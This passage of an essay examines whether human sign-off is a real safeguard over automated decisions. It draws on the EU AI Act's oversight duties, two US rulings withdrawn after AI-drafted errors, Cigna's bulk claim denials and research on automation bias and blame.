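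Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review. An official with 60 files a day could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to read them, but no court has yet had reason to decide this.

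The Act requires a second signature only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work where it would be disproportionate, although a wrong match in these areas could do great harm.

Both articles, like the logging duties, will apply to benefit claims only from December 2027. The European Union's 2026 amendments also weakened a related duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now need only take measures to support its development.

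### Awareness without its causes

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They mainly criticize it for making the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias when the provider controls only some of the causes. A provider can change the screen and the instructions. The deployer sets each official's workload, which affects how tired they get, and decides what happens to those who fall behind, but Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

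A provider could interpret its duty as requiring it only to display a notice. That might do little, since general warnings about AI errors had mixed results in Vicente and Matute's experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this interpretation because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and they argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes. Their reading is reasonable, but an office that wants to do the minimum will prefer the narrower one until a court or a technical standard rules it out.

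The law's focus on over-reliance alone could also push signers to override correct drafts. A provider might fill its interface with warnings that the output could be wrong. If this leads to more wrongful overrides, the provider has met its duty, but the deployer and the claimants suffer from the extra errors. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this because they consider a human's wrongful override less serious than deference to a machine, though a claimant who loses a benefit because of such an override would probably see no difference.

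The duty is also hard to enforce. A single bad approval is not enough to show automation bias, because a careful person can also make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions the signers received and how quickly they approved cases.

There may also be no agreed right answer to judge the decision against. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a recruitment system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The provider has promised that each group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate, but the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. The official who approves the list has clear evidence that the system missed this target. Approving the list might still be lawful, because EU discrimination law depends on the context and does not use the 80% threshold.

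Some systems are exempt from these duties. A provider may decide for itself that a system in a sensitive field poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task. Systems that profile people don't qualify. Automation bias undermines this exemption, because a tool meant only to prepare a decision can end up determining it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to consider this bias before claiming the exemption. They also want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and most of the standards are unfinished, so there is still time to include it.

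Even with full compliance with the AI Act, an official who has the training, authority and awareness it requires could still follow the agents so closely that Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

### Two court orders withdrawn in 2025

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers in the cases pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, a drug company. His opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who were not in the lawsuit and quoted allegations that were not in the complaint.

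The judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges wrote that their offices had released the drafts before finishing the usual checks.

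If those accounts are right, the rulings are poor examples of automation bias, because nobody seems to have weighed the AI's output and accepted it. The signature failed as a safeguard because an order could be signed without anyone checking the citations. Software that blocked filing until someone had opened each cited case would have stopped both rulings. Wingate has since adopted a paper version of this, in which a second clerk reviews every draft and staff attach printed copies of the cases it cites.

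Both errors were discovered within weeks because the rulings were public and the losing sides had lawyers with a reason to read them closely. A claimant who receives a two-line refusal of benefits has much less to check. The judges took responsibility, but US judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings, so they risked their reputations but not their money.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna signed denials on a far larger scale. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), published by the news organisation ProPublica, described the system. Cigna's software, PXDX, checked the code for each test or treatment against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary, and put claims that did not match in batches for a doctor to deny. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters,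 "We literally click and submit."

Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, or roughly 75 doctors working full time for the two months. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in one month. Even if they did nothing else for 160 working hours, they had less than ten seconds per claim.

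Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said that PXDX is a simple code-matching tool that does not use AI and speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said that the review denies nobody care, since it takes place after treatment. That is true, but the patient may then have to pay the bill. The speed of the reviews does not show that the denials were wrong. If the codes really did not match, a doctor who read the whole file might often have reached the same result.

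But some patients have a good reason for an unusual test, and only someone who reads the file can discover it. Cigna could not rely on identifying these patients through appeals, because it estimated in its own documents that only 5% of people would appeal.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. The judge found that the patients had plausibly alleged a breach of their insurance plans, which required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. The judge ruled only on whether the complaint was adequate and did not determine how Cigna's doctors had worked.

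California's Physicians Make Decisions Act allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its software is too simple to be AI. It also covers reviews that take place after treatment.

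The Act states what the clinician must consider, which is more useful than requiring a signature, since Cigna's denials were already signed. It sets no minimum time, but nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds, so a regulator with the time stamps would have a strong case. The Act's reach is limited because many large American employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and federal law largely shields their health plans from state insurance rules.

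### Does the nearest human take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a person who had little control over it. She compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

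One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light went out when the system signalled the valve to close, whether or not it had closed, so the operators understandably concluded that it was shut. They received much of the early blame. An arbitrator would be in a similar position if an agent left the foreman's text messages out of a file that looked complete.

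The argument fits a later case even better, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone and that Uber's inadequate safety procedures had contributed to the crash. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

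The pattern is not universal. The press and the patients' lawyers criticised Cigna much more than they criticised its doctors, and the two judges accepted responsibility for mistakes that had begun with junior staff. In European law, the GDPR and the AI Act impose their duties and fines mainly on organisations rather than on individual signers, so a benefits office would answer to the regulator for an official's four-minute approval. The official could still face discipline at work, and a doctor could face a complaint to the licensing board.

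A supplier can also be liable, although claimants may gain little from this. A 2024 EU directive makes manufacturers of defective software liable without proof of negligence if the software reaches the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not compensate someone for a wrongly refused benefit.

### Should an institution first prove that oversight works?

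In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that most of them assign people a task they cannot do reliably. Green also argues that the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed tool. When the tool fails, officials and suppliers can blame the person who should have caught the mistake.

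Some evidence supports the claim that a human presence lends legitimacy. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* summarises a growing body of research in which people felt more comfortable with AI decisions when a human took part. They may assume that the human can explain the result or change it. If a doctor, for example, can do neither, patients trust the system more without being any safer. This shows that governments could use signatures to win acceptance for bad tools, though it does not prove that they do.

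Green would move the burden of proof to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and approve or reject it.

This demand is reasonable for a benefits office, which can test its signers on past cases, but it is harder to meet in arbitration, where there are few cases. It could also keep a useful tool out of use while agencies continue with a worse manual process whose reliability nobody ever had to prove. Agencies should therefore compare the new arrangement with the one it would replace rather than with a perfect reviewer.

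Even if a system were proven accurate, there would still be reason to require a signature, because a named signer must explain the decision to the claimant and can be questioned by an appeal body. In the two withdrawn rulings, the lawyers knew whom to ask for a correction. If an office attributes a refusal to "the system", each department can say another is responsible.

Responsibility can also make people more careful. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants made fewer automation-bias errors than the others. The task used a simulator with gauges that anyone could check, so the result supports holding people responsible for errors they can find. It is not evidence that responsibility helps with errors they cannot see.

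### What makes blame fair?

Suppose agents prepare the refusal of a benefit using last year's income, although the claimant had sent a new payslip, and an official approves it. The office should correct the decision and make up the lost payments, whether the official, the manager or the supplier was at fault, and the claimant should not have to find out which. Whether the official deserves blame is a separate question that depends on the conditions in which they worked.

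Time is the easiest condition to check. An official who must finish 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is too little to read 30 pages. If that official missed the payslip on page 22, whoever set the target is more to blame. An official who had 40 minutes and spent them on something else is mostly to blame for missing it.

The official also needs the authority to change the outcome, in practice as well as formally. Officials have less authority in practice if they must write a two-page justification for each draft they reject and lose a bonus for falling behind, or if a manager routinely reverses their corrections.

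Finally, the official is at fault only if they could reasonably have found the payslip. If the agents left it out of the file and gave no sign that it existed, the fault lies with whoever designed or approved the search. But an official who ignored two different income figures in the summary could have caught the mistake without reading the whole file.

These conditions are often unmet before a mistake occurs, and the signer may be the first to notice. An official who knows that eight minutes is too short should be able to return a file unsigned, or to record on it that they did not read the evidence. An official who signs without saying so, and lets the claimant believe the file was fully reviewed, bears some of the blame, though much less if they would have lost their job for speaking up.
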